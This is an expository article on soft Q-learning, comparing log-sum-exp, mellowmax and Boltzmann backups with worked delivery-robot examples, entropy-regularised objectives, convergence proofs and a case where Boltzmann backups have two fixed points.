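# Soft Q-learning and the softmax Bellman operator

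## Q-learning, its maximum and three soft replacements

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a reinforcement learning algorithm for learning by trial and error which action to take in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns from numerical rewards instead of labelled examples. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, and it updates each estimate by assuming that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value. The update formula therefore contains a maximum over the action values. Soft Q-learning replaces this maximum with a smooth function of all the action values. Several such functions are in use under overlapping names, and they behave quite differently.

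### States, actions and Q-values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action a in its current state s, receives a reward r, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions, possibly at random. A reward k steps away is weighted by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards.

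A delivery robot is in a corridor, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. It can drop its parcel there, which earns 0.8 and ends the task, or walk on to a hall with two doors for no immediate reward. In the hall, leaving the parcel at the left door earns 1 and leaving it at the right door earns 0, and either choice ends the task. The Q-values in the hall are therefore 1 and 0. In the corridor, dropping the parcel has a value of 0.8, while walking has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if the robot will pick the left door and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if it will pick each door with equal probability. So the robot should walk only if it will choose well in the hall.

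The optimal Q-values, written Q*, are those of an agent that always chooses well later. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, b)

Here R(s, a) is the average immediate reward, the sum runs over next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest value in each state.

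Q-learning estimates Q* without knowing R or P. After each step the agent nudges one entry of its table towards a target built from what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

The number α is a learning rate. Each such update is called a backup because it carries value from the next state back to the current one, one step at a time. Suppose the robot starts with zeros everywhere, uses α = 0.5, and walks to the left door every time. The first trip raises the value of the left door to 0.5 but leaves the value of walking at 0, because the hall's value was still 0 when walking was updated. The value of walking rises to 0.225 on the second trip and to 0.45 on the third.

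In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) described the maximum as "the best the agent thinks it can do" from the next state, and warned that the estimates behind it may be poor early in learning. The target does not depend on what the robot actually does next. If the robot tries the right door as an experiment, the target for the value of walking still comes from the left one. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, which means the agent can behave in one way while learning the value of behaving in another.

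Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to Q* with probability one if rewards are bounded and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, so that the steps shrink slowly enough to correct any early error but fast enough to average out the noise. Finally, the proof requires a separate table entry for each state-action pair. Watkins had already shown that convergence can fail with other representations.

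### Why the maximum leads to one answer

The Bellman operator applies a backup to every state-action pair at once, using the true rewards and transition probabilities. Whether repeated applications converge depends on how the operator changes the distance between two tables of Q-values, measured as the largest difference between matching entries.

A function of several numbers is a non-expansion if its outputs for any two lists of inputs differ by no more than the largest difference between corresponding entries. The maximum is a non-expansion. If two lists differ by at most 0.3 in every position, their largest entries also differ by at most 0.3. When the Bellman operator acts on two tables a distance d apart, the rewards are the same for both and cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. The maxima at each next state differ by at most d, averaging over next states cannot widen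 that gap, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γd. Since γ is below one, the operator is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor.

The operator can therefore have only one fixed point, meaning a table that it leaves unchanged, because two fixed points at distance d would have to satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d to be zero. Repeated applications converge to it from any starting table. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 is at most about 0.05 after fifty applications.

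This argument relies on only one property of the maximum, which is that it is a non-expansion. In *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, Littman and Szepesvári (1996) replaced the maximum with an arbitrary summary of the action values and showed that the equation still has a unique solution if the summary is a non-expansion. Q-learning with the new summary still converges to that solution from sampled experience, under conditions on the learning rates like those of Watkins and Dayan. Their list of non-expansions includes the minimum, the median, the mean and any fixed weighted average of these, but excludes averages with Boltzmann weights, which one of the three soft backups below uses.

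### Neural networks in place of tables

Tables do not work for problems such as playing a video game from its screen, where almost no state occurs twice. The deep Q-network, or DQN, instead uses a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one Q-value per action. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such networks on seven Atari games, with the last four screen images as the state and between 4 and 18 actions depending on the game. Their agent stored its recent experience in a replay memory of a million frames and learned from random samples of it, which broke up the strong correlation between consecutive frames. It followed the ε-greedy rule, choosing a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. They lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. A later version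 from the same group added a target network, a copy of the main network that supplies the values inside the maximum. This copy stays fixed between periodic updates, so the learning targets do not shift every time the main network changes. The convergence theorem for tables does not apply to either version of DQN.

The maximum uses the same estimates to select an action and to evaluate it, so noise inflates the result. Double Q-learning counters this by keeping two sets of estimates, one to select the action and the other to evaluate it. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, adapted the idea to DQN by using the target network as the second set. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that the target network is a delayed copy of the online network and stays correlated with it, so some overestimation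 remains.

### The three soft backups

Each soft backup keeps the form of the Q-learning target and changes only how it summarizes the values at the next state. Here, Q₁, …, Qₙ are those values, and τ > 0 is the temperature, which sets how soft the summary is.

- Log-sum-exp backup: τ log Σ exp(Qᵢ/τ)
- Mellowmax backup: τ log [ (1/n) Σ exp(Qᵢ/τ) ], which equals the log-sum-exp minus τ log n
- Boltzmann backup: Σ pᵢQᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(Qⱼ/τ)

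The weights pᵢ also define the Boltzmann policy, which picks action i with probability pᵢ. Better actions are more likely, but every action has a positive probability.

The two doors in the hall have action values 1 and 0, so the ordinary maximum is 1. At τ = 0.5 the two exponentials are e² ≈ 7.389 and 1, which sum to 8.389. The log-sum-exp is 0.5 × log 8.389 ≈ 1.063, and subtracting 0.5 × log 2 ≈ 0.347 gives a mellowmax of 0.717. The Boltzmann weights are 7.389/8.389 ≈ 0.881 and 0.119, so the Boltzmann average is 0.881 × 1 + 0.119 × 0 = 0.881.

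| Temperature τ | Log-sum-exp | Mellowmax | Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 1.063 | 0.717 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 3.991 | 0.525 | 0.550 |

All three approach the maximum as the temperature falls to zero. As it rises, mellowmax and the Boltzmann average approach the plain mean, here 0.5, while the log-sum-exp grows without limit. Only the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum. Jeong and Lee (2024), in *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning*, show that it lies between the maximum and τ log n above it, where n is the number of actions, and that it reaches the upper limit when all the actions are equally good. The excess comes from a bonus for keeping the policy random. Whether a temperature is high or low depends on the size of the gaps between Q-values. With 18 actions and τ = 0.5, the excess can reach about 1.45, which is large in a game whose rewards are all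 1, 0 or −1 but very small in one whose rewards run into the thousands.

In the corridor example, the robot's choice depends on the backup. Dropping the parcel is still worth 0.8, while walking is worth 0.9 under the maximum, 0.957 under the log-sum-exp, 0.793 under the Boltzmann backup and 0.645 under mellowmax. The Boltzmann and mellowmax backups therefore wrongly rank dropping above walking. The log-sum-exp correctly ranks walking first, but it would still do so if dropping the parcel earned 0.93, which would make dropping the better choice.

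Mellowmax and the log-sum-exp differ only by τ log n. In a task that never ends and offers n actions in every state, this constant raises every Q-value by the same amount, γτ log n / (1 − γ), so both operators rank the actions the same way. They can disagree in the robot's task because it does end, and the constant isn't added to the value of an action that ends it. The log-sum-exp therefore biases the choice towards continuing, and mellowmax biases it towards stopping.

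The log-sum-exp and mellowmax are both non-expansions. If no input rises by more than δ, no exponential grows by more than a factor of exp(δ/τ), so neither does their sum, and after the logarithm the output has risen by at most δ. Asadi and Littman (2017) proposed mellowmax for this property and prove it this way in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*. The Boltzmann average lacks the property because its weights change with the values. If the 1 rises to 1.1 and the 0 falls to −0.1, no input changes by more than 0.1, but the Boltzmann average rises from 0.881 to 1.000, a change of 0.119. Mellowmax and the log-sum-exp rise by only 0.080.

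Asadi and Littman wanted a replacement for the maximum to meet four requirements. It should be able to approximate the maximum arbitrarily closely, be a non-expansion, be differentiable, and give some weight to actions that are not currently the best. The maximum fails the last two. The mean cannot approximate the maximum, and a fixed blend of mean and maximum, which corresponds to ε-greedy choice, is not differentiable. The Boltzmann average meets every requirement except non-expansion.

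### One name, several formulas

Papers use "softmax Bellman operator" and similar terms for different formulas. In *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, Song, Parr and Carin (2019) use the phrase for the Boltzmann average. Asadi and Littman use "softmax operator" for the whole family of soft replacements for the maximum, and offer mellowmax as an alternative to the Boltzmann average. The "soft Bellman backup" in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* by Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) is the log-sum-exp, with an integral in place of the sum because their actions are continuous. Song and colleagues note that the "Boltzmann backup operator" in work on entropy bonuses also uses the log-sum-exp. Jeong and Lee apply "soft Q-learning" to both the log-sum-exp and Boltzmann versions, with a prefix to tell them apart. From here on, "soft Q-learning" without a prefix means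 the log-sum-exp version.

The symbols also vary between papers. Song and colleagues write τ for the inverse temperature, so their settings of 1, 5 and 10 are temperatures of 1, 0.2 and 0.1 in the notation used here. Haarnoja and colleagues write α for the temperature, which most papers on Q-learning use for the learning rate.

### Softening the backup and softening the choice

The backup, which determines what the agent learns, and the policy, which determines how it acts while learning, can each be soft without the other. Ordinary Q-learning with a Boltzmann policy keeps the hard maximum in its target, and in the tabular case it still converges to Q* as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Song and colleagues instead put the Boltzmann average into DQN's target and kept its ε-greedy policy, so any change in the scores had to come from the backup. Haarnoja and colleagues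 soften both. They stress that a Boltzmann policy alone is not equivalent to their method, because it randomises the current action without steering the agent towards states where it will have many good options later.

The same split appears in software. The sample code in *Soft Q-Learning*, a documentation page for the Python library coax, creates a Boltzmann policy with a temperature of 0.1 and passes a temperature to the log-sum-exp update as a separate argument. The example sets the two temperatures equal, but the code does not require this.

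Only off-policy methods can separate the choice of action from the backup. SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, builds its target from the action the agent takes next. Asadi and Littman show that if the agent picks that action with a Boltzmann policy, the average target is exactly the Boltzmann backup. Softening the choice of action in SARSA therefore also softens the backup and introduces any problems with the Boltzmann average.

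### What a guarantee can mean

The "guarantees" claimed for a soft method may concern whether it converges, how close its result is to the optimal values, or how many resources it needs to learn, and proving one of these does not prove the others.

Littman and Szepesvári's result guarantees that Q-learning with the log-sum-exp or mellowmax converges to a single set of estimates when the values are stored in a table, but it doesn't guarantee that those estimates lead to good behavior. The plain mean is also a non-expansion, and Q-learning with the mean converges to the values of an agent that acts at random. The delivery robot would settle on 0.45 for walking and always drop its parcel in the corridor.

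Closeness means that the result lies within a known distance of the optimum. For the log-sum-exp, the range given by Jeong and Lee implies that the final Q-values are at least Q* and at most γτ log n / (1 − γ) above it, so a low enough temperature makes the gap arbitrarily small. Closeness does not require convergence. Song and colleagues' bound on how far repeated Boltzmann backups can end up below Q* holds even where the values never converge. A small gap in Q-values is not quite the same as a small loss of reward, since the loss depends on whether the gap changes which action has the highest value.

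Regret is the reward that an agent gives up while learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. Watkins and Dayan's theorem puts no limit on it. A robot that carries its first million parcels to the wrong door before it begins to improve can satisfy every condition of the theorem.

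## The entropy bonus and the log-sum-exp backup

An ordinary Q-learning agent maximises reward alone, while a soft agent also earns a bonus at every step for the entropy of its policy. The log-sum-exp backup, τ log Σ exp(Q/τ), gives the value of a state when the agent makes the best trade-off between reward and entropy.

### Entropy as part of the reward

Entropy measures how random a choice is. For a policy π that picks action i with probability πᵢ, it is

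H(π) = −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ

Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action. It reaches its largest value, log n, when all n actions are equally likely. For the robot choosing between two doors, a 50–50 split has an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.693, and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.325.

The entropy-regularised objective adds τ times the policy's entropy to the reward at every step. The agent maximises the expected value of

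Σ γᵗ [ rₜ + τ H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

where π(·|sₜ) is the list of action probabilities in the state at time t. The temperature τ is the price of one unit of entropy in units of reward. Because future bonuses count too, the agent has a reason to head for states where it can act randomly at little cost.

### The best trade-off in a single state

In a state with fixed Q-values Q₁, …, Qₙ, the agent chooses action probabilities πᵢ to maximise Σ πᵢQᵢ + τH(π). The reward term is largest when all the probability is on the best action, and the entropy term is largest when the probability is spread evenly.

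Let Z = Σ exp(Qⱼ/τ), so that the Boltzmann policy is pᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/τ)/Z. Taking logarithms gives Qᵢ = τ log pᵢ + τ log Z. Substituting this for each Qᵢ in the objective gives

Σ πᵢQᵢ + τH(π) = τ log Z − τ Σ πᵢ log(πᵢ/pᵢ)

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from p, written D(π‖p), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 implies that −D(π‖p) = Σ πᵢ log(pᵢ/πᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ − Σ πᵢ = 0, with equality only when the two policies are identical. So no policy can do better than τ log Z, and only the Boltzmann policy achieves it.

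Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) derive the optimum this way in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. The identity is much older than reinforcement learning. Richemond and Maginnis (2017) point out in *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* that physicists know it as the Gibbs variational principle and probability theorists as the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

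In the hall, with door values of 1 and 0 and τ = 0.5, always taking the left door scores 1, and choosing by coin toss scores 0.847 (0.5 in expected reward plus 0.347 in entropy bonus). The Boltzmann policy takes the left door 88.1% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.881 and its entropy bonus is 0.183, and their sum equals the log-sum-exp value of 1.063, up to rounding. The Boltzmann backup uses the same policy but backs up only the expected reward of 0.881.

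### The soft Bellman equation

Putting this one-state solution into every state gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

V(s) is the soft value of state s, and the sum in its formula is over the actions b. The soft Q-value includes the entropy bonuses of all later steps but not the current one, because the current action is already fixed.

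With soft Q-values of 0.957 for walking and 0.8 for dropping the parcel, the soft-optimal robot walks 58% of the time. Its average discounted reward, excluding the entropy bonus, is about 0.796, which is less than the best policy's 0.9 and slightly less than the robot would earn by always dropping the parcel in the corridor. The robot ranks its actions correctly but loses reward because, at this temperature, it often picks the worse one.

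### Penalising distance from a reference policy

A more general objective, Σ πᵢQᵢ − τD(π‖π̄), replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy π̄. The same algebra gives a maximum of τ log Σ π̄ᵢ exp(Qᵢ/τ), and the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to π̄ᵢ exp(Qᵢ/τ).

If the reference policy takes the right-hand door 90% of the time, the robot at τ = 0.5 takes the left-hand door only 45% of the time, and the value of the hall falls to 0.247. If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the robot never takes that action, however large its Q-value.

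If the reference policy is uniform, D(π‖π̄) equals log n − H(π), so subtracting the penalty is the same as adding the entropy bonus, except for the constant τ log n. The maximum value is then mellowmax.

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) use the reference policy to encode prior knowledge in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*. A designer who knows that walking into a wall is usually a mistake can give that action a low probability without ruling it out. Fox et al. warn that a badly chosen reference policy can slow learning.

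### Where the idea came from

The earliest of these methods dealt with randomness that the environment imposes on the agent, and did not aim to make the agent's behavior random. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2005) studies how to control systems disturbed by noise. In one example, a spider can walk home over a narrow bridge across a lake or go around the lake. A sober spider takes the bridge because it is the shortest route, but a drunk one does better to go around.

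Kappen assumed that the cost of steering grows with the square of the effort, that noise and steering act in the same directions, and that steering costs less where noise is larger. A logarithmic change of variable then makes the equation for the optimal cost linear. The optimal cost is −λ log of the sum of exp(−S/λ) over all possible paths, where S is the cost of a path and λ, which depends on the noise, acts as a temperature. This is a log-sum-exp over whole paths, with costs in place of rewards. It was attractive because a computer can estimate the sum by simulating random paths, without solving an equation over every state.

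*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2007) found a similar simplification for problems with discrete states. The agent directly changes the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and its control cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the original ones. Todorov chose this cost because it gives the best control an explicit formula and makes the Bellman equation linear in exp(−v), where v is the optimal cost from a state. In a shortest-path problem, a large enough cost per step makes the control cost negligible, and the solution recovers the shortest paths. According to the survey *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), Theodorou and Todorov connected the two lines of work in 2012.

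In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used entropy to predict people's behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behavior, but many reward functions can explain the same behavior, and people do not act perfectly. Ziebart and colleagues chose the most random distribution over paths that still matched the observed behavior on average, to avoid building in any other preferences. Paths with equal reward get equal probability, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

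They tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77.3% for a model that applied a Boltzmann policy to ordinary optimal Q-values, and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

The two probabilistic models treat branching differently. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The Boltzmann policy on ordinary Q-values splits its probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Without discounting, the soft Bellman equation does too, because the shared road leads to a junction with two equally good options, which adds τ log 2 to the road's value and doubles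 its odds.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, an agent that weighted whole paths by the exponential of their reward would give extra weight to lucky outcomes it cannot control. At τ = 0.1, it would value an even gamble between 1 and 0 at 0.93. The soft Bellman equation gives the gamble a value of 0.5, because it averages over next states outside the logarithm. Ziebart and colleagues had handled chance in 2008 by assuming that it had little effect on behavior. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaced that assumption with causal entropy, a form of entropy designed for information that arrives step by step.

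Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), gave a further reason for randomness: staying as uncertain as the data allow minimises the worst-case error of a prediction. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the resulting model, in which a person is an agent that maximises its return plus an entropy bonus.

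Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to exact probabilistic inference when the outcomes of actions are deterministic, and to variational inference, an approximate method, when they are random. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) used approximate inference to derive an update for a soft Q-function. Haarnoja and colleagues describe entropy in the 2012 paper as an intermediate step towards a policy that maximises ordinary reward.

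Fox and colleagues wanted randomness mainly at the start of learning, when value estimates are noisy and committing to the apparent best action is risky, so they lower the temperature as data accumulate. Haarnoja and colleagues also wanted the final policy to be random. They argue that an agent that has learned all the good ways to do a task explores better, recovers better from disturbances, and is a better starting point for learning a more specific task.

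### Why repeated soft backups converge

Like mellowmax, the log-sum-exp is a non-expansion, and it remains one when a fixed reference probability multiplies each exponential. This is because the derivative with respect to each action's value is that action's Boltzmann weight, as Asadi and Littman show for mellowmax. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the change in the output is a weighted average of the changes in the inputs. By contrast, the Boltzmann average has derivatives that can be negative or greater than one, and its backup can have several fixed points.

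The proof that the ordinary Bellman operator is a contraction uses only this property, so the soft operator is also a contraction with the same factor γ. Repeated soft backups therefore converge to a single table.

The fixed-point table also solves the entropy-regularised problem. Any policy's soft Q-values satisfy a similar equation, with the policy's expected Q-value plus its entropy bonus in place of the log-sum-exp. The one-state derivation shows that this sum never exceeds the log-sum-exp, so no policy has soft Q-values above those of the fixed point. The Boltzmann policy at the fixed point attains them.

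### How much reward the bonus can cost

For a given starting state, let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy and E(π) its expected discounted entropy. Entropy at each step lies between 0 and log n, so E(π) lies between 0 and log n/(1 − γ). Let π* be a policy that maximises reward alone, and let πτ be the soft-optimal policy, which maximises J + τE. Then

J(π*) ≤ J(π*) + τE(π*) ≤ J(πτ) + τE(πτ) ≤ J(πτ) + τ log n/(1 − γ)

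The first step holds because entropy is never negative, the second because πτ is optimal for the combined objective, and the third because entropy is at most log n. The soft-optimal policy therefore loses at most τ log n/(1 − γ) in true discounted reward.

For an Atari game with 18 actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and a temperature of 0.03, the bound is 0.03 × 2.89/0.01, or about 8.7. If the agent could earn one point at every step, its discounted return would be 100, and a loss of 8.7 would be tolerable. But if a perfect player scores one point every 20 steps, the whole return is only about 5, so the bound allows the soft agent to lose all of it.

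An agent can lose nearly as much reward as the bound allows. Suppose it must choose between two rooms and then stay in the chosen one forever. The quiet room has a single action, which gives a reward of 0.08 per step, and the busy room has 18 actions that give no reward. With the same settings, the quiet room has a soft value of 8, and the busy room has a soft value of 8.67, all of it from entropy. After discounting by one step, the difference is 22 times the temperature, so the agent enters the busy room almost every time. It then loses 0.99 × 8 = 7.92 in discounted reward, compared with the bound of 8.67.

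Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.5 in the Atari example requires a temperature of about 0.0017. At that temperature, an action whose Q-value is only 0.01 higher than another's is more than 300 times as likely to be chosen, so the policy is almost deterministic wherever the gaps are larger. The bound proves that the loss goes to zero as the temperature does, but it doesn't guarantee a small loss at temperatures where the policy is noticeably random.

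### When the bonus changes the goal

In a smaller example with a short horizon, option A gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Option B gives a reward of 0.9 and leads to a final state, where each of ten actions gives zero reward and ends the task. Without discounting, an agent that maximizes only reward chooses A.

The soft value of the last state is τ log 10, so the soft agent compares 1 for A with 0.9 + 2.303τ for B. It prefers B once τ exceeds about 0.043. At τ = 0.1 it chooses B 79% of the time, and as the temperature rises further, the odds in favour of B approach ten to one. A Boltzmann policy applied to the ordinary Q-values would never choose B more often than A, so the reversal comes from the entropy bonus inside the backup and not from random choice alone.

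The result also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the ten worthless actions were a single button, the last state would have no entropy and the agent would still prefer A. Adding nine copies of that button changes no reward, but it can change which option the agent prefers.

Penalizing distance from a uniform policy removes this problem, because choosing evenly among the ten actions then earns neither a bonus nor a penalty. But it can cause the opposite mistake, as in the corridor, where mellowmax ranks dropping the parcel above walking.

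The entropy bonus and the uniform-policy penalty differ by a constant, τ log n, which also matters in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared the two in Atari games and found that the choice "made a big difference", because a positive constant at every step rewards longer episodes.

Rescaling the rewards can also change which option the agent prefers. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c changes the quantity at each step to cr + τH, which equals c(r + (τ/c)H). The outer factor c does not change which policy is best, so the rescaling has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by c. If options A and B paid 100 and 90, the preference would switch at τ ≈ 4.3.

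### Soft Q-learning as a policy-gradient method

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that increases expected return, rather than deriving a policy from Q-values. Schulman and colleagues proved that soft Q-learning makes the same adjustment under certain conditions.

Their argument starts from the fact that the formula for the Boltzmann policy also works in reverse. Any set of soft Q-values splits into a state value and a policy:

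Q(a) = V + τ log(π(a)/π̄(a))

For a single decision with reward r, Q-learning reduces the squared error ½(Q(a) − r)², whose gradient is the gradient of Q multiplied by Q − r. The gradient of Q is the gradient of V plus τ times the gradient of log π, so the error gradient also has two parts. Averaged over actions drawn from π, the log π part equals −τ times the policy gradient of the regularised reward, and the V part equals the gradient of the squared error in the state value, with its target held fixed. One Q-learning step therefore both improves the policy and corrects the state value.

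In the two-door example, suppose both estimates start at zero, the reference policy is uniform and τ = 0.5, so the robot tries each door half the time. With a step size of 1, the average Q-learning step raises the left door's value by 0.5 and leaves the right door's value unchanged. The policy part of the step raises the left door's value by 0.25 and lowers the right door's by 0.25, which shifts probability to the left door. The value part raises both by 0.25, which does not change the policy.

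For longer tasks, Schulman and colleagues prove the same equality with targets that cover several steps. The equality requires the policy-gradient method to include future entropy penalties in the return, which many such methods don't do. The actions must also come from the current Boltzmann policy, which rules out ordinary replay memory because it holds actions from older policies. The equality holds only on average, so one method's updates can still be noisier than the other's.

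Soft Q-learning weights the value error by 1/τ relative to the policy gradient. At the common setting of τ = 0.01, this weight is 100, whereas Schulman and colleagues had found that 0.5 worked well in A2C, a standard policy-gradient method that also learns state values. A weight of 100 made learning unstable in both methods. After they rescaled the gradients to match A2C's usual weight, soft Q-learning's learning curves closely followed those of the policy-gradient method.

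Haarnoja and colleagues derived a similar connection at about the same time. Richemond and Maginnis later gave a shorter proof based on the Gibbs principle, though they describe it as rigorous only for single decisions and heuristic for longer tasks.

Schulman and colleagues suggest that the equivalence may partly explain why Q-learning often works despite very inaccurate value estimates. An error that shifts every action's value in a state by the same amount leaves the Boltzmann policy unchanged, so an agent can improve its behavior while its values are still inaccurate. The explanation applies only loosely to DQN, which uses a hard maximum, an ε-greedy policy and replayed data.

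## The Boltzmann backup and its failure to converge

The Boltzmann backup averages the Q-values at the next state with weights pᵢ proportional to exp(βQᵢ), where β = 1/τ. Unlike the log-sum-exp and mellowmax, this average is not a non-expansion, so the standard convergence proof does not apply. In some small problems, repeated backups fail to reach a single answer, although the values always stay within a known distance of the optimum.

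### How an average can enlarge a difference

With fixed weights, raising one value by 0.1 raises an average by at most 0.1. Boltzmann weights move with the values. When a good action improves, the average rises because that action is worth more, and it rises again because the action takes weight from worse ones. Writing B for the Boltzmann average, the derivative contains both effects:

∂B/∂Qᵢ = pᵢ [1 + β(Qᵢ − B)]

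If the weights were fixed, the derivative would be just pᵢ. The other term comes from the change in the weights, and it is positive for an action whose value is above the average and negative for one whose value is below it.

In the hall with door values of 1 and 0 and τ = 0.5, the derivative of the Boltzmann average is 1.09 with respect to the left door's value and −0.09 with respect to the right door's. Because the second derivative value is negative, raising the right door's value can lower the average. If that value rises from 0 to 0.1, the robot gives the right door more weight, and the average falls from 0.881 to 0.872.

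The derivatives add up to one, because adding the same amount to every Q-value raises the average by that amount. If one derivative is negative, the others add up to more than one. Raising the good action's value and lowering the bad action's value by the same amount then moves the average by more than that amount.

For two actions there is an exact limit to this effect. Let g be the gap between their values and let v = βg/2. The derivatives for the better and the worse action are

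½(1 + tanh v) + ½v(1 − tanh² v) and ½(1 − tanh v) − ½v(1 − tanh² v)

where tanh v, the hyperbolic tangent, is the difference between the two weights. If neither value may change by more than δ, the average moves furthest when each value moves by δ in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. The expansion factor is therefore the sum of the absolute derivatives. It equals one for small gaps. Once the gap exceeds about 1.28 temperatures, the worse action's derivative is negative and the factor becomes

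tanh v + v(1 − tanh² v)

The derivative of this expression is 2(1 − tanh² v)(1 − v tanh v), so the expression peaks where v tanh v = 1, at v ≈ 1.20. Substituting tanh v = 1/v reduces the expression to v, so the largest expansion factor is also about 1.20. It occurs when the gap is about 2.4 times the temperature.

The temperature enters only through v, so lowering it moves the peak to smaller gaps between action values without reducing its height. The Bellman operator also multiplies differences by γ, so with two actions this argument guarantees a contraction only when 1.20γ < 1, or γ below about 0.83. More actions raise the factor. When one action's value is about four temperatures above those of 17 equal ones, the factor is 1.97, and the guarantee requires γ below about 0.51. Deep Q-learning commonly uses γ = 0.99, which is above both limits.

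### A problem with two answers

Littman showed in 1996 that the Boltzmann average is not a non-expansion. This left open whether the backup ever fails to converge in an actual decision problem, because an operator can converge without being a contraction.

Asadi and Littman knew of no published problem in which the Boltzmann backup had two fixed points, so they built one. It has two states, one of them terminal, and a discount factor of 0.98. In the starting state, action a gives a reward of 0.122 and keeps the agent there with probability 0.66. Action b gives a reward of 0.033 and keeps the agent there with probability 0.99. If the agent doesn't stay, the task ends. Always choosing b is best and has a value of about 1.11, compared with 0.35 for always choosing a.

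The advantage of b depends on the agent's estimate of the starting state's value. Suppose β = 16.55, a temperature of about 0.06. If the estimate is 0.5, b leads a by only 0.07 and gets just 77% of the Boltzmann weight, which leaves enough weight on a to keep the estimate low. If the estimate is 0.8, b leads by 0.17 and gets 94%, which keeps the estimate high. For any estimate between 0.55 and 0.9, one backup changes it by less than 0.001.

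Asadi and Littman found two fixed points at this β. For some starting values, a backup moved the estimates further from the fixed points, and progress was extremely slow between the two points. Two fixed points exist over a range of β, so the example does not depend on one exact value.

They then ran SARSA on the same problem. Its update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. With a Boltzmann policy at β = 16.55 and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimates never settled. A fixed learning rate leaves some noise in any method, but under a contraction the estimates would hover around one point. Here the noise kept carrying them from one fixed point to the other.

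The backup's failure affects the values in this example, but an agent that acted greedily on either set of values would still choose correctly. Action b ranks above a whenever the starting state is worth more than about 0.28, which is true at every fixed point. A SARSA agent with a Boltzmann policy does lose reward, because it takes a more often at the lower estimate.

Asadi and Littman also checked how common such failures are by generating 200 random problems with two to ten states and two to five actions. Boltzmann backups failed to finish within 1,000 iterations on eight of them and had more than one fixed point on three. Mellowmax had no failures and needed fewer iterations on average (201 versus 232). The failures can therefore occur in problems that weren't designed to cause them, but they were rare in this sample.

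### How far the values can fall

Song and colleagues asked how bad the values can get when the backups do not converge. They compared a run of ordinary backups with a run of Boltzmann backups, both starting from the same table.

A Boltzmann average never exceeds the maximum, so the values in the Boltzmann run never exceed those in the ordinary run. Let ζ be the largest gap between the maximum and the average at any state and any point in the run. After the first backup, the Boltzmann values are at most γζ below the ordinary ones. Each later backup shrinks the existing shortfall by a factor of γ and adds at most γζ, so the total is at most γζ + γ²ζ + … = γζ/(1 − γ). Since the ordinary run converges to Q*, the Boltzmann values in the long run stay between Q* − γζ/(1 − γ) and Q*, but they may keep changing within that range without converging.

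To turn this into a number, Song and colleagues prove that

ζ ≤ (n − 1) max{ 1/(β + 2), 2Qmax/(1 + exp β) }

where n is the number of actions and Qmax is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ.

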